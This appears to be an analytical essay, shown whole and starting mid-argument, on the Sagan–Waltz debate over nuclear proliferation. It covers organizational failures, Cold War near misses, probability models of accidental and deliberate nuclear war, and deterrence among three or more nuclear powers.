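Sagan's evidence is convincing about what officers recommended, but less convincing about why. Eisenhower had spent most of his adult life in the army. He differed from Twining most clearly in his job, which made him responsible for what happened after a war. This fits Sagan's point about narrow responsibilities better than his claim about the kind of people who become officers, and it suggests that a general who takes power might become more cautious. Civilians have also considered preventive attacks, so civilian control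 helps only if the civilians in charge care about the consequences. In Truman's time, some prominent civilians called for preventive war, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the navy secretary, Francis Matthews. In the early 1960s, civilian officials asked whether Moscow would support an American strike on China's nuclear sites.

Leitenberg (1995) disputes the common assumption that senior officials rarely considered or recommended using nuclear weapons outside the crises over Berlin and Cuba. If he is right, the weapons went unused partly because leaders kept turning down proposals to use them. Sagan's case draws support from how often officials made such proposals, though the leaders' restraint favors Waltz.

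### Bombers, submarines and the forces that survived

Waltz, who thought a few well-hidden weapons were enough, blamed the superpowers' enormous arsenals on "decades of fuzzy thinking" about deterrence. Sagan asked why such thinking could not also lead a state to build weapons that are easy to destroy.

Sagan gave several reasons to expect militaries to leave their nuclear weapons vulnerable to attack. Concrete shelters cost money that a service would rather spend on more missiles or aircraft. Protecting weapons may also require new equipment and new units, which established units see as rivals. Officers who plan to strike first, or to fire as soon as they are warned of an attack, have little interest in weapons that can survive one. And organizations tend to learn from failure, so they may not notice a weakness until an enemy exploits it.

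In the mid-1950s, the US Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range nuclear bombers, planned to send them in a crisis to overseas bases on the edge of the Soviet Union, where a surprise attack could have destroyed them. The routine dated from the Second World War, when the air force had not faced air attacks on its long-range bomber bases. Air force rules increased the danger by concentrating each base's facilities to save on pipelines and roads. Analysts at RAND, including Wohlstetter, pointed out the problem, but SAC officers resisted, fearing that outsiders would interfere in their operations and that the air force would be embarrassed before Congress. The analysts succeeded only by bypassing these officers and briefing senior air force leaders. SAC then adopted a plan that relied on bases in the United States and refuelling in flight.

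The navy was reluctant to build the Polaris missile submarines, although submarines became the least vulnerable part of the American arsenal. Eisenhower was cutting budgets, and senior naval officers feared that missiles would take money from their traditional programmes, so they wanted SAC to pay for the missiles. Even submariners were unenthusiastic, because they thought submarines were for sinking ships with torpedoes. Supporters of Polaris within the navy had to seek backing from the Killian Committee, a group of civilian outsiders. The air force was slow to develop intercontinental missiles for similar reasons. In 1956 General Curtis LeMay, the head of SAC, ranked them sixth among the air force's weapons, behind four new aircraft and a cruise missile.

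Even a well-designed nuclear force can be vulnerable if military routines reveal where it is. The Soviet Union put triple fences around its secret missile silos to protect the warheads from theft, and built wide curves into the access roads so that long transporters could get through. American analysts learned to recognize this pattern in photographs. In the 1970s the Soviet navy sent many unencrypted messages to its missile-submarine base at Petropavlovsk through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk, assuming that the Americans could not spy there. But it had put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor near the cable, and an American submarine, the *Halibut*, found and tapped the cable. According to Sagan, the US Navy could then trail each Soviet missile submarine on patrol in the Pacific with an attack submarine.

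Predictable routines can leave a deterrent force open to attack, as happened to Egypt's conventionally armed air force in June 1967. Egypt had over twice as many combat aircraft as Israel, and President Nasser publicly described his bombers as a deterrent. Egyptian fighters patrolled every morning around dawn, when commanders thought an attack most likely, and landed at about 7:30. The Israelis attacked at 7:45, when the crews were at breakfast and most of the aircraft were lined up wing tip to wing tip. Israel destroyed nearly the whole force within hours.

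Waltz answers that American and Soviet nuclear forces did become survivable, and that neither country attacked while the other's forces were still vulnerable. Sagan replies that civilians had to force the American services to change. He expects forces to remain vulnerable for longer in states where civilians lack that power, and cites China's slow progress toward survivable forces after its first nuclear test.

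The American and Soviet mistakes did not leave either country open to a disarming attack. In the 1970s the Soviet Union had more than a thousand land-based missiles, so it could have retaliated even if the US Navy had sunk every missile submarine it was following. A small arsenal has no such reserve, so its safety depends on how the state hides it. Suppose an enemy has an 80 per cent chance of finding any one of ten hidden missiles. If it has to find each one independently, its chance of finding all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. But if the state hides all ten in the same way, and recognizing the method is enough to find them all, the chance is 80 per cent.

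Waltz's argument works best in the first case, while Sagan's examples of fences and cables resemble the second. A state can protect itself by using several hiding methods, but it must then work against the organizational habit of doing things the same way every time.

### Normal accidents

Some scholars of organizations think that well-run ones can handle dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. They recommend backup systems, learning from mistakes, and strong training and discipline. Perrow disagreed in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will eventually have serious accidents, however hard people try to prevent them. In an interactively complex system, many parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily understand. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other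 quickly in a fixed order, leaving little time to work out what has gone wrong. Nuclear power plants have both features. Perrow classed universities as complex but loosely coupled, so people there usually have time to understand a problem before they must deal with it.

The warning systems, command posts and weapons of large nuclear arsenals also interact in many ways, and states deliberately make them fast to allow prompt retaliation.

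In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan added organizational politics to Perrow's theory. Some commanders care more about readiness, the size of their unit or their own careers than about safety. When something goes wrong, leaders usually find it easier to blame an operator than to change the system, so operators have a reason to hide mistakes. Strong discipline and loyalty can make this worse by encouraging cover-ups.

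Backup systems can also cause the accidents they are meant to prevent. In the early 1960s the United States had a radar station at Thule in Greenland to warn of Soviet missiles. If contact with Thule failed, SAC needed to know whether the cause was a broken link or an attack, so the base also had sensors that could detect a nuclear explosion. SAC then added a third check, a B-52 armed with hydrogen bombs that circled overhead and whose crew could report whether the base was still there. If the bomber had crashed at Thule and one of its bombs had exploded, the radar would have gone dead, the sensors would have detected a nuclear explosion and the crew would have stopped answering, all of which would have pointed to a Soviet attack.

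According to Sagan, nobody at the Pentagon or SAC had imagined this. In January 1968 a B-52 on this mission did crash a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion.

### What went wrong during the Cuban missile crisis

Sagan's main evidence comes from October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and demanded their removal. At the start of the crisis, the Strategic Air Command secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, then launched the tenth over the Pacific in a test scheduled before the crisis. Nobody responsible had considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and mistake the test for an attack. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles to allow launch without outside authorization.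 After the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep this from higher authorities.

On 25 October a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. The incident triggered a faulty alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, which signalled to the fighter pilots there that war might have begun. They ran to their aircraft, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

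Two days later an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia. Its pilot was navigating by the stars on a new route over the North Pole, and according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the northern lights kept him from taking good readings. Soviet fighters took off with orders to shoot him down. The Americans sent up F-102 fighters to escort him home, and because of the alert these carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. The U-2 had entered Soviet airspace 101 minutes before Defense Secretary Robert McNamara heard it was missing, according to HistoryNet. Kennedy responded, "There's always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word."

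On 28 October the North American air defence command received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Officers learned it was a false alarm only after no explosion occurred. A radar operator had loaded a test tape that simulated an attack, and the control room had mistaken it for a real one.

Another incident became widely known only after Sagan's book came out. The US Navy was using depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) describes how three officers voted on whether to fire the torpedo, and one, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Witnesses disagree about how close the submarine came to firing.

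These discoveries have changed how historians see the crisis. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) traces a shift from early accounts of brilliant management by Kennedy to later ones of miscalculation, late compromise and good luck. An essay from the United States Institute of Peace describes Kennedy as often "only dimly aware" of events elsewhere. Waltz's theory is mainly about what Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted, but neither leader chose to send a plane over Siberia or load a tape in a radar station.

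### Waltz's answer

Waltz pointed out that none of these incidents led to war. He thought accidents were mainly a problem for large forces, and that all nuclear states had controlled their weapons, even when the weapons were crude and relations with rivals were at their worst. In his view, the Cuban crisis also showed that fear of accidents makes them less likely to lead to war, because Kennedy and Khrushchev settled quickly when they saw that they might lose control. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein 2025) agrees that the dread of inadvertent nuclear war pushed both men towards a settlement, but also credits people lower down, such as base commanders and submarine captains, with stopping dangerous escalations.

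Fear of accidents can make leaders end a crisis sooner, but accidents can still happen before it ends. The fear also works only while leaders believe accidents are likely, so a leader who accepted Waltz's view that control is easy would have less reason to end a crisis quickly.

Sagan thought that new nuclear states would be more accident-prone than the superpowers, even though they would have fewer weapons. Poorer states can afford fewer safety devices, and secret programmes get no outside scrutiny. Leaders who fear that a first strike will kill them may give junior commanders permission to fire. Unrest may put weapons in the middle of a fight between rival factions.

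Many of these states also border their enemies, so from the start they have very little time to check a warning. The superpowers had hours when they relied on bombers. Missiles cut this to about thirty minutes in the 1960s, and it fell below ten minutes only in the 1970s, after the superpowers had gained years of experience.

In Perrow's theory, the size of an arsenal affects its complexity, while the time available to check a warning affects how tightly coupled the system is. A small arsenal is less complex, which supports Waltz, but neighbours with missiles have little time to check a warning, so they are tightly coupled however few missiles they have. A small state can loosen that coupling by keeping its warheads apart from its missiles. Sagan accepted that most of the safety problems would stay dormant while states did this, but he expected them to emerge quickly once states deployed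 weapons ready for use.

### Whether near misses are evidence of safety

In *A nuclear Iran*, the transcript of a debate with Sagan at Columbia University in 2007, Waltz said that no nuclear-armed country had ever suffered a military attack that threatened its manifestly vital interests. He called this "100 percent true". But the claim is about deliberate attacks, and the risk of accident could be serious even if every such attack has been deterred.

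The near misses do set some limits on that risk. Suppose the superpowers went through twenty incidents like those of 1962. If each had carried an even chance of war, the chance of surviving all twenty would have been about one in a million, so it is hard to believe that each was that dangerous. But if each had carried a 2 per cent chance, the chance of surviving them all would have been about two in three. We therefore can't infer much from survival about whether the risk was 2 per cent or almost nothing.

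Different things kept these incidents from escalating. During the Tampa alarm, the United States did not retaliate on the strength of one warning, which suggests that its procedures left room for error. In Wisconsin, an officer improvised, and over Siberia the outcome depended partly on where the Soviet fighters were and partly on luck. The events at Vandenberg and Malmstrom created dangers that nothing happened to set off. Only the Tampa case is much evidence of a safe system, and even there the officers had enough time to wait and see.

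A near miss can also make a system safer if people learn from it, but Sagan found little sign of this after 1962. Higher authorities either did not hear about the serious problems or did not recognize them, and American commands repeated many of the risky operations during a nuclear alert in October 1973. Washington and Moscow did set up a direct communications link after the 1962 crisis. The link helped leaders clear up misunderstandings, but it could not prevent errors such as a radar operator loading the wrong tape.

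On balance, the near misses are evidence against the safety of nuclear weapons, because strong incentives did not give even the United States the strict control that Waltz expected, and most of the incidents ended well for reasons that another state could not count on. They do not show that war was likely in 1962. Knopf doubts that the record alone can settle the debate unless there are several nuclear wars. He also warns against simply acting on whichever theory is right more often, because the few cases it gets wrong could be nuclear wars.

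### Whether better organizations would be enough

In his review for The National Interest, Trachtenberg found Sagan's position odd because Sagan seems to object only to badly managed nuclear weapons. If states could make their forces survivable and safe, Sagan would apparently have to agree that Waltz was right. Trachtenberg's own objection, that nuclear crises reward whoever seems more willing to take risks, would still apply.

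Sagan doubted that states would fix these problems completely. The United States could encourage civilian control abroad, but he expected this to work best in the countries that needed it least. It could share warning systems and advice on protecting weapons, but new nuclear states would not want to reveal their weaknesses, and Washington would worry about seeming to approve of the spread of nuclear weapons. He favoured sharing technology that only made weapons safer, but warned that this too could backfire if it persuaded states that they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert.

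Sagan also wanted the United States and Russia to become more like some of the new nuclear states, with very small arsenals, dismantled weapons stored away from their missiles and aircraft, and civilians in charge of the warheads. In this he concedes much of Waltz's point that small arsenals are easier to control. His proposal also makes it harder to meet all his own requirements at once. Warheads in a central store are less likely to go off by accident, but an enemy that finds the store could destroy them all at once. In a crisis, a government that moves its warheads out to protect them may appear to be preparing to attack.

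## How the total risk changes as nuclear-armed states are added

Sagan explained how nuclear accidents happen, and Waltz explained why leaders avoid nuclear war, but neither estimated how often to expect either event. Each additional nuclear-armed state adds to the risk of accidents, because it is another place where something can go wrong. But the total risk may not rise, because it also depends on deliberate war, which a new arsenal might make less likely.

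### Accidents alone

Suppose each nuclear-armed state has the same small chance *p* of an accidental or unauthorized nuclear use in any year, and nothing that happens in one state or year affects any other. The chance that a state gets through a year without such use is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* states all get through *T* years, or *nT* state-years, is (1 − *p*)ⁿᵀ. The chance of at least one such use is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵀ.

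Nobody knows the true value of *p*. The table uses 0.1 per cent a year, purely as an illustration, over 50 years.

| Nuclear-armed states | State-years | Expected number of accidental uses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 9 | 450 | 0.45 | 36% |
| 18 | 900 | 0.90 | 59% |

Going from nine states to eighteen doubles the expected number of accidents but less than doubles the chance of having at least one, because some of the extra accidents would happen in a world that had already had one. Some early critics of nuclear weapons feared much faster growth. Goldstein and Miller, in *Accidental War*, expected the probability of an accidental war to multiply in a "terrifying, geometric progression".

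Adding years raises the total risk in the same way as adding states. Nine states over a century have the same 59 per cent chance as eighteen over 50 years, so the cumulative risk keeps growing even if no other state gets the bomb. Bunn (2026) makes this point about nuclear war in general in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, noting that even a one-in-a-thousand annual chance adds up in the long run. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) use a nearly identical formula in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the yearly rate of events and *t* is the number of years. A rate of 1 per cent a year gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one event in a century.

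New nuclear states may be more or less safe than the old ones. Sagan would expect them to be less safe, while Waltz thought that a handful of bombs is easier to guard than thousands. If the existing nine states each had a yearly accident risk of 0.1 per cent, their total risk over 50 years would be about 36 per cent. Adding nine newcomers would raise it to about 84 per cent if each had a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent, or to about 42 per cent if each had a yearly risk of 0.02 per cent. Newcomers add to the total risk unless they make the existing states more careful.

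### Adding deliberate war

Suppose each of *n* nuclear-armed states has a yearly accident risk *a*, and each of *m* hostile pairs (two such states that could plausibly fight) has a yearly risk *w* of deliberate nuclear war. If all the risks are small, the total yearly risk is roughly *na* + *mw*.

A strict count might class only five of today's 36 pairs of nuclear-armed states as hostile: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea, and India with Pakistan and China. Adding Russia's hostility to Britain and France would make seven. Most of the other pairs are allies or partners, or are too far apart to have a dispute. A state usually builds a bomb with one or two enemies in mind, so the number of hostile pairs tends to grow roughly in proportion to the number of states. If each new state added one or two hostile pairs to the original five, a world of eighteen nuclear-armed states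 would have between 14 and 23 hostile pairs out of 153.

Hostile pairs can also appear without another state acquiring a bomb. Bunn describes a dramatic increase in hostility between the United States and both Russia and China, which raises *m* or *w* while *n* stays at nine. A political settlement could lower *m* or *w*.

Suppose that *a* is 0.1 per cent, *w* is 0.2 per cent and there are five hostile pairs. The yearly risk is then 0.9 per cent from accidents and 1.0 per cent from deliberate war, a total of 1.9 per cent. If *k* more states get the bomb, the total stays level only if the risk per hostile pair falls to (*mw* − *ka*)/*m′*, where *m′* is the new number of hostile pairs. The next table assumes that each new state brings one hostile pair. All the inputs are again illustrative.

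| Nuclear-armed states | Hostile pairs | War risk per pair that keeps the total at 1.9% | Required fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 0.200% | none |
| 10 | 6 | 0.150% | 25% |
| 12 | 8 | 0.088% | 56% |
| 15 | 11 | 0.036% | 82% |
| 18 | 14 | 0.007% | 96% |
| 19 | 15 | 0 | 100% |

The risk of deliberate war cannot fall below zero, while the risk of accidents rises with every new state. Beyond a certain number of states, therefore, no improvement in deterrence can keep the total risk constant. That number is *n* + *mw*/*a*, or 19 with these inputs. It would be 109 if accidents were ten times rarer, so the answer depends heavily on the accident rate, which nobody has measured.

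It also depends on treating every event as equally bad, so that an unauthorized explosion that starts no war counts as much as a full nuclear exchange. Steward (2017), in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes multiplying the probability of an attack by its impact. If a typical accident did a tenth as much harm as a typical deliberate war, the limit would again be 109 states. But if accidents usually happened in crises and led to war, they might do as much harm as deliberate wars.

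The required falls in the table are demanding because they apply to all hostile pairs. A Japanese bomb might make China more careful about Japan, but it is hard to see why it would make India and Pakistan more careful about each other. A fairer test of one state's decision to arm counts only the risks from its own quarrels. Suppose that, before the state arms, its one nuclear-armed enemy has a yearly chance *u* of using a bomb on it. Arming replaces that chance with *w* + *a*. The total falls only if *u* − *w* is greater than *a*, which means that the new arsenal must prevent more deliberate nuclear attacks than it causes accidents.

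This condition is hard to meet, because no state has used a nuclear weapon on an unarmed enemy since 1945, so *u* may be small even before the new state arms. If the new state's enemy has no bomb, *u* is zero, and arming can only raise the risk of nuclear use. Waltz can reply that the main benefit of the spread is fewer conventional wars, which this sum leaves out. That defence is reasonable, but by making it he would give up the claim that more nuclear states make nuclear use less likely.

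### Why the direction of change is not enough

Economists had studied this trade-off before the Sagan–Waltz debate. Intriligator and Brito (1981), in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war*, argued that another nuclear-armed state can lower the risk of deliberate war while raising the risk of an accidental one. If a government strikes one rival first, the others might retaliate or take advantage of its depleted arsenal, so an additional nuclear-armed state gives it another reason to hold back. But the new state also has its own warheads, crews and warning systems, any of which can fail.

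Each additional nuclear-armed state probably brings a smaller benefit than the last. When only two states have nuclear weapons, a third gives an attacker its first armed bystander to worry about. A tenth adds little to the worry that seven bystanders already cause, but it may add as much accident risk as the third did. The total risk could therefore fall for a while and then rise as more states arm.

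Fifteen years later, Brito and Intriligator (1996), in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, explained why such arguments seldom settle anything. Even if we knew that each state becomes less likely to start a deliberate nuclear war as the number of nuclear powers grows, we could not say whether the total risk rises or falls. A model has to specify both the size and the direction of the change in each state's risk.

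Suppose that nine states each have a 0.20 per cent yearly chance of starting a deliberate nuclear war, for a total of 1.8 per cent. If a tenth state arms and all ten become more cautious, the total can still rise. It rises to 1.9 per cent if each state's risk drops to 0.19 per cent, but falls to 1.7 per cent if each state's risk drops to 0.17 per cent.

Going from *n* nuclear-armed states to *n* + 1 lowers the total risk of war only if each state's risk of starting one falls by more than 1/(*n* + 1) of its previous level. That means a fall of more than a third when a third state arms, and more than a tenth when a tenth state does. Doubling the number from nine to eighteen lowers the total only if each state becomes less than half as likely to start a war as before. The risk of accidents would add to this total.

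Brito and Intriligator thought that most models in economics and political science could not supply such numbers, and Waltz's theory doesn't supply them either. It explains why fear of retaliation should make governments more careful, but not how much more careful. Waltz came close to giving a number when he wrote in 1988 that the probability of major war among nuclear-armed states approaches zero. But if that is true of the existing nuclear powers, another one can hardly make war among them rarer, and it still adds a new risk of accidents.

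Sagan is in a somewhat better position. If each state's risk of starting a war stayed the same or rose as others armed, adding a state would raise the total, and he would not need to know by how much. But he accepts that leaders can see how terrible a nuclear war would be, so he cannot rule out that they would become more cautious, and he needs to show that the risk of accidents outweighs this caution. His evidence about American bombers and radar stations shows that accidents are possible, but it does not give their rate, so we cannot compare them with the wars deterrence might prevent.

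Knopf reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. He argues that nuclear weapons both stabilize and destabilize relations between states, so a government deciding whether to build them faces a trade-off whichever effect is stronger. A state also faces a trade-off in how it handles the weapons it has. Baum and colleagues point out that keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice is thought to discourage an enemy attack but also makes an accidental launch more likely.

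Brito and Intriligator suspected that accidents and other inadvertent behaviour would matter most when more states acquired the bomb. This favours Sagan, though it is their judgment and does not follow from their result. Intriligator seems to have kept this view. In *Peace Science and Peace Economics Can Help Win the Fight* (2011), he described possible chains of new nuclear states starting from North Korea, Iran and Burma, and called this a "dangerous development".

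### What 77 years without a nuclear war can establish

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. If the yearly risk has been constant at *r*, the chance of going 77 years without a nuclear war is (1 − *r*)⁷⁷.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Average time between wars | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% |
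| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 93% |
| 1% | 100 years | 46% |
| 2% | 50 years | 21% |
| 3.8% | 26 years | 5% |

Statisticians often reject a hypothesis if it would make what happened less than 5 per cent likely. By that standard, zero events in 77 years rule out a constant yearly risk above about 3.8 per cent, which is why the record is said to allow a risk near 4 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The true risk may be far lower.

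Physicists who count rare particles have the same problem of estimating a rate when they have seen no events. *Late-Night Thoughts About the Significance of a Small Count* calculates that, in this case, one can be 90 per cent sure that the expected number of events is below 2.3. Spread over 77 years, that gives an upper limit of about 3 per cent a year. At 95 per cent confidence, the expected number is below 3.0, which gives the higher figure of almost 4 per cent a year.

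We can use the record to rule out very high risks more easily than to tell low ones apart. Steward concludes that nothing in the data can distinguish a nuclear war every 100 years from one every 10,000. As the table shows, 77 years without a nuclear war is only about twice as likely in the second case as in the first, so someone who initially thought the two equally plausible should now favour the safer one by about two to one. That is some evidence for Waltz, but not nearly enough to show that the risk is close to zero.

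The risk of accidents in new nuclear states is even harder to estimate. The nine nuclear powers have together had roughly 500 state-years since 1949 without an accidental nuclear explosion, which suggests a yearly risk per state of at most about 0.6 per cent. But the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, and Britain account for nearly half of those years. Pakistan and North Korea, the two most recent to test a bomb, have only about 48 state-years between them. Their record alone is consistent with a risk of up to 6 per cent a year for each. The absence of accidents so far is therefore weak evidence for or against Sagan's claim that newcomers are more dangerous.

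Counting from 1945 instead would give one nuclear war, since the United States used nuclear weapons that year. Baum and colleagues give several reasons not to infer a yearly risk from that count. Japan had no bomb to retaliate with, and no country will again invent the first nuclear weapon in the middle of a world war. The risk also changes with political events. And if a nuclear war had killed most people, few would be left to study the record, so the survivors of a dangerous period will tend to see a history without such a war. This last problem applies mainly to very large wars, since a limited nuclear exchange would leave plenty of people to record it.

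A long peace may not need a special explanation. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulated wars between states from 1823 to 2003, assuming that the chance of a large war never changed. Most of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the one after 1940, with five or fewer large wars in 64 years. The same model gives a 43 per cent chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years. Nuclear weapons may still have reduced the risk, but the real peace is too short to distinguish their effect from an ordinary quiet period.

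### Estimates from crises and near misses

Since there have been no nuclear wars to count, some researchers count the steps that could lead to one. This is useful because the early steps have happened, although the last ones have not. Martin Hellman, a professor at Stanford University, modelled a crisis like that of 1962 in four steps. In his figures, as set out by Baum and colleagues, an event that could start such a crisis occurs about six times a century, and about a third of these events lead to a crisis. He assumed a 10 to 50 per cent chance that the crisis leads to nuclear use, and the same range for the chance that this grows into a full-scale war. Multiplying the four numbers gives a yearly risk of full-scale war of between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent. The 25-fold spread comes entirely from the last two steps, for which there are no data.

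Steward uses three crises as trials: Cuba in 1962, the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 and the Kargil conflict of 1999. If each had carried a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all three without one would still have been 51 per cent. At that risk, three such crises in about 60 years would mean one nuclear war a century on average. The choice of crises is debatable. He includes 1973 because Israel reportedly armed aircraft with nuclear weapons, but Egypt and Syria had none, so the case provides little evidence about confrontations between two nuclear-armed enemies.

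Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, made a more elaborate estimate using Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising an initial estimate in the light of evidence. He started with two guesses at the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war. Kennedy put it at between a third and a half, and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, at 1 per cent. Lundgren took a midpoint of about 21 per cent and lowered it because no war had followed. After allowing for other crises, he estimated that the Cold War had carried a 14 per cent chance of deliberate nuclear war.

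He then assessed accidents and false alarms, giving more weight to those that left leaders only minutes to decide. He estimated that these had carried a 35 per cent chance of nuclear war. The two routes together gave a 44 per cent chance of nuclear war over the 44 years of the Cold War, or about 1.3 per cent a year.

Much of this estimate depends on one incident. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence and was breaking standard procedure. Lundgren counted this as a case of the Soviet system mistaking a malfunction for an attack, but one could argue that Petrov was part of the system and that it worked. When Lundgren left the incident out, the risk from accidents and false alarms fell from 35 to 15 per cent, which would lower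 the combined figure to about 27 per cent.

Other estimates are broadly similar. Hellman put the overall risk of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year, with a range of 0.3 to 3 per cent. In *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia*, Rethink Priorities combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters and arrived at about 0.38 per cent a year. All are below the 3.8 per cent ceiling, so they are consistent with the record. But they draw on many of the same incidents and opinions, so their rough agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be.

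### Failures with a shared cause

In practice, one cause can produce several failures, so the risks in different states and years are not always independent, as this section has so far assumed. Lundgren lists two occasions in 1980 when American screens showed attacking missiles that did not exist. The same faulty computer chip caused both, so they were not two independent tests of the warning system. The many incidents of October 1962 took place in one crisis under the same two leaders. Surviving them is therefore less reassuring than surviving the same number of incidents in different decades and under different governments.

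For a given average risk per state, if accidents can share a cause, the formula for independent accidents overstates the chance of at least one accident and understates the chance of several together. Suppose two states each have a 10 per cent chance of an accident over some period. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 19 per cent and the chance of both is 1 per cent. If the same cause always produces both, each of these chances is 10 per cent. Understating the chance of several accidents may be the more serious error, because one accident in peacetime is easier to contain than two during a crisis.

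Crises are the most important shared cause. Baum and colleagues explain that high tension makes deliberate attacks and some kinds of false alarm more likely, and makes leaders more inclined to believe a false alarm. Bunn, drawing on Sagan, adds that accidents are more likely to happen in a crisis and more likely to escalate.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a state has one serious false alarm a year, at a random time, and is in crisis 1 per cent of the time. If a false alarm leads to a launch once in 100,000 cases in calm periods and once in 100 cases in a crisis, crises account for about 91 per cent of the yearly risk, although they last less than four days a year. Doubling the time spent in crisis nearly doubles the risk, even with the same equipment and crews.

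The risks of accidents and deliberate conflict are linked, so they can't simply be added together. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models a conventional war that can turn nuclear by accident. A state's conventional forces affect how long the war lasts, and so how likely such an accident is. On this view, a state's accident risk depends partly on whom it is fighting and for how long.

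The risk a new nuclear-armed state adds therefore depends on how it affects crises. If it has no serious quarrels and stays out of other states' crises, it adds little more than its own small peacetime risk of an accident. If it creates new crises, or draws existing nuclear powers into its old ones, it raises their accident risk as well as its own. If its arsenal prevents crises that would have involved those powers, it could lower their accident risk, perhaps by more than the risk it adds. If either Canada or Iran acquired nuclear weapons, the number of nuclear-armed states would rise from nine to ten, but there is no reason to expect the total risk to change by the same amount in both cases.

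## What a third nuclear power does to deterrence between two

A third nuclear power creates dangers that cannot arise when only two states have nuclear weapons. The estimates of total risk treated most conflicts as quarrels between two states, with the other nuclear powers looking on, but a third power may gain from a war between the other two. If it attacks one of them in secret, it may escape punishment because the victim has another state to suspect. Weapons that it builds against one rival may also alarm the other.

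### The three-person duel

A puzzle about three marksmen, sometimes called a truel, shows how a bystander can gain. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* traces it to 1946. In a version that the American writer Martin Gardner popularised, A always hits, B hits 80 per cent of the time and C hits half the time. They draw lots for the firing order, then take turns firing one shot each until only one is alive. Each knows how accurate the others are.

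A and B aim at each other, because each is the other's most dangerous opponent. C does best by firing into the air while both are alive, because A and B then fight each other and C gets the first shot at the survivor. If C hit A instead, B would have the next shot, and C would survive only 11 per cent of the time. If C hit B, A would certainly kill C.

| What happens between A and B | Chance | A survives | B survives | C survives |
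|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fires first and hits B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| B fires first and hits A | 40% | 0% | 44% | 56% |
| B fires first and misses, then A hits B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Overall | | 30% | 18% | 52% |

The figure of 56 per cent comes from the duel between C and B. C wins with the first shot half the time. Otherwise C gets another chance only if B misses, so C's chance of winning is *p* = 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2 × *p*), which gives 5/9.

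The weakest player also does best under some other rules. Suppose all three fire at once, each at the more accurate of its two opponents. A hits B, while B and C both fire at A. Nobody fires at C, who is the only survivor after one round 90 per cent of the time. In this version, however, C gains by shooting at A. "The Truel" (1997), by Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams, compares many sets of rules and finds that small changes, such as to the number of rounds, can alter the best strategy. Some patterns are more robust, including the disadvantage of being the best shot. The paper also finds that an indefinite number of rounds can discourage shooting, because nobody can count on having the last shot.

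The puzzle leaves out retaliation, which nuclear deterrence depends on. Unlike a dead duellist, a state with a second-strike capability can shoot back after it is hit. Suppose that anyone who is hit gets one last shot at the attacker, and that all three can survive if nobody fires. If A shot B, B's last shot would kill A 80 per cent of the time, so A would do better to hold fire as long as the others did, and C would have no fight to profit from.

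The duel is therefore a better guide to states whose weapons an enemy could destroy in one attack. Even then, the bystander gains only if the war is small or far away, because fallout could reach its cities and its trade might collapse. A power that expects to gain from a war between its rivals still has less reason to help prevent one. Deutsch and Singer hoped that third parties would mediate, but a third party will do so only if it wants the dispute to end.

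### Punishing an attacker when there are several suspects

Threatening to punish an attacker works only if the victim can tell who attacked. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modeled this problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, mainly with cyberattacks in mind. (This is Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, not Bruce, whose work on war was cited earlier.) Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, can fail because the victim misses an attack, imagines one that never happened, or blames the wrong state.

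In the model, at most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender sees imperfect evidence and decides whom to punish, if anyone. It gains *y* from retaliating but loses 1 if the target is innocent. If it thinks a suspect is guilty with probability *β*, its expected payoff from retaliating is *y* − (1 − *β*), so it retaliates only if *β* is greater than 1 − *y*. A defender whose *y* is 0.4 has to be more than 60 per cent sure.

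Such a defender cannot punish either of two equally likely suspects, even if it is certain that one of them is guilty, because it is only 50 per cent sure of each. Suppose that X carries out four out of five attacks, Y carries out the rest, and the defender cannot tell from the evidence which of them was responsible. It is 80 per cent sure that any given attack came from X, so it punishes X and never Y. If Y starts attacking as often as X, the defender becomes only 50 per cent sure that X is guilty, so it punishes neither.

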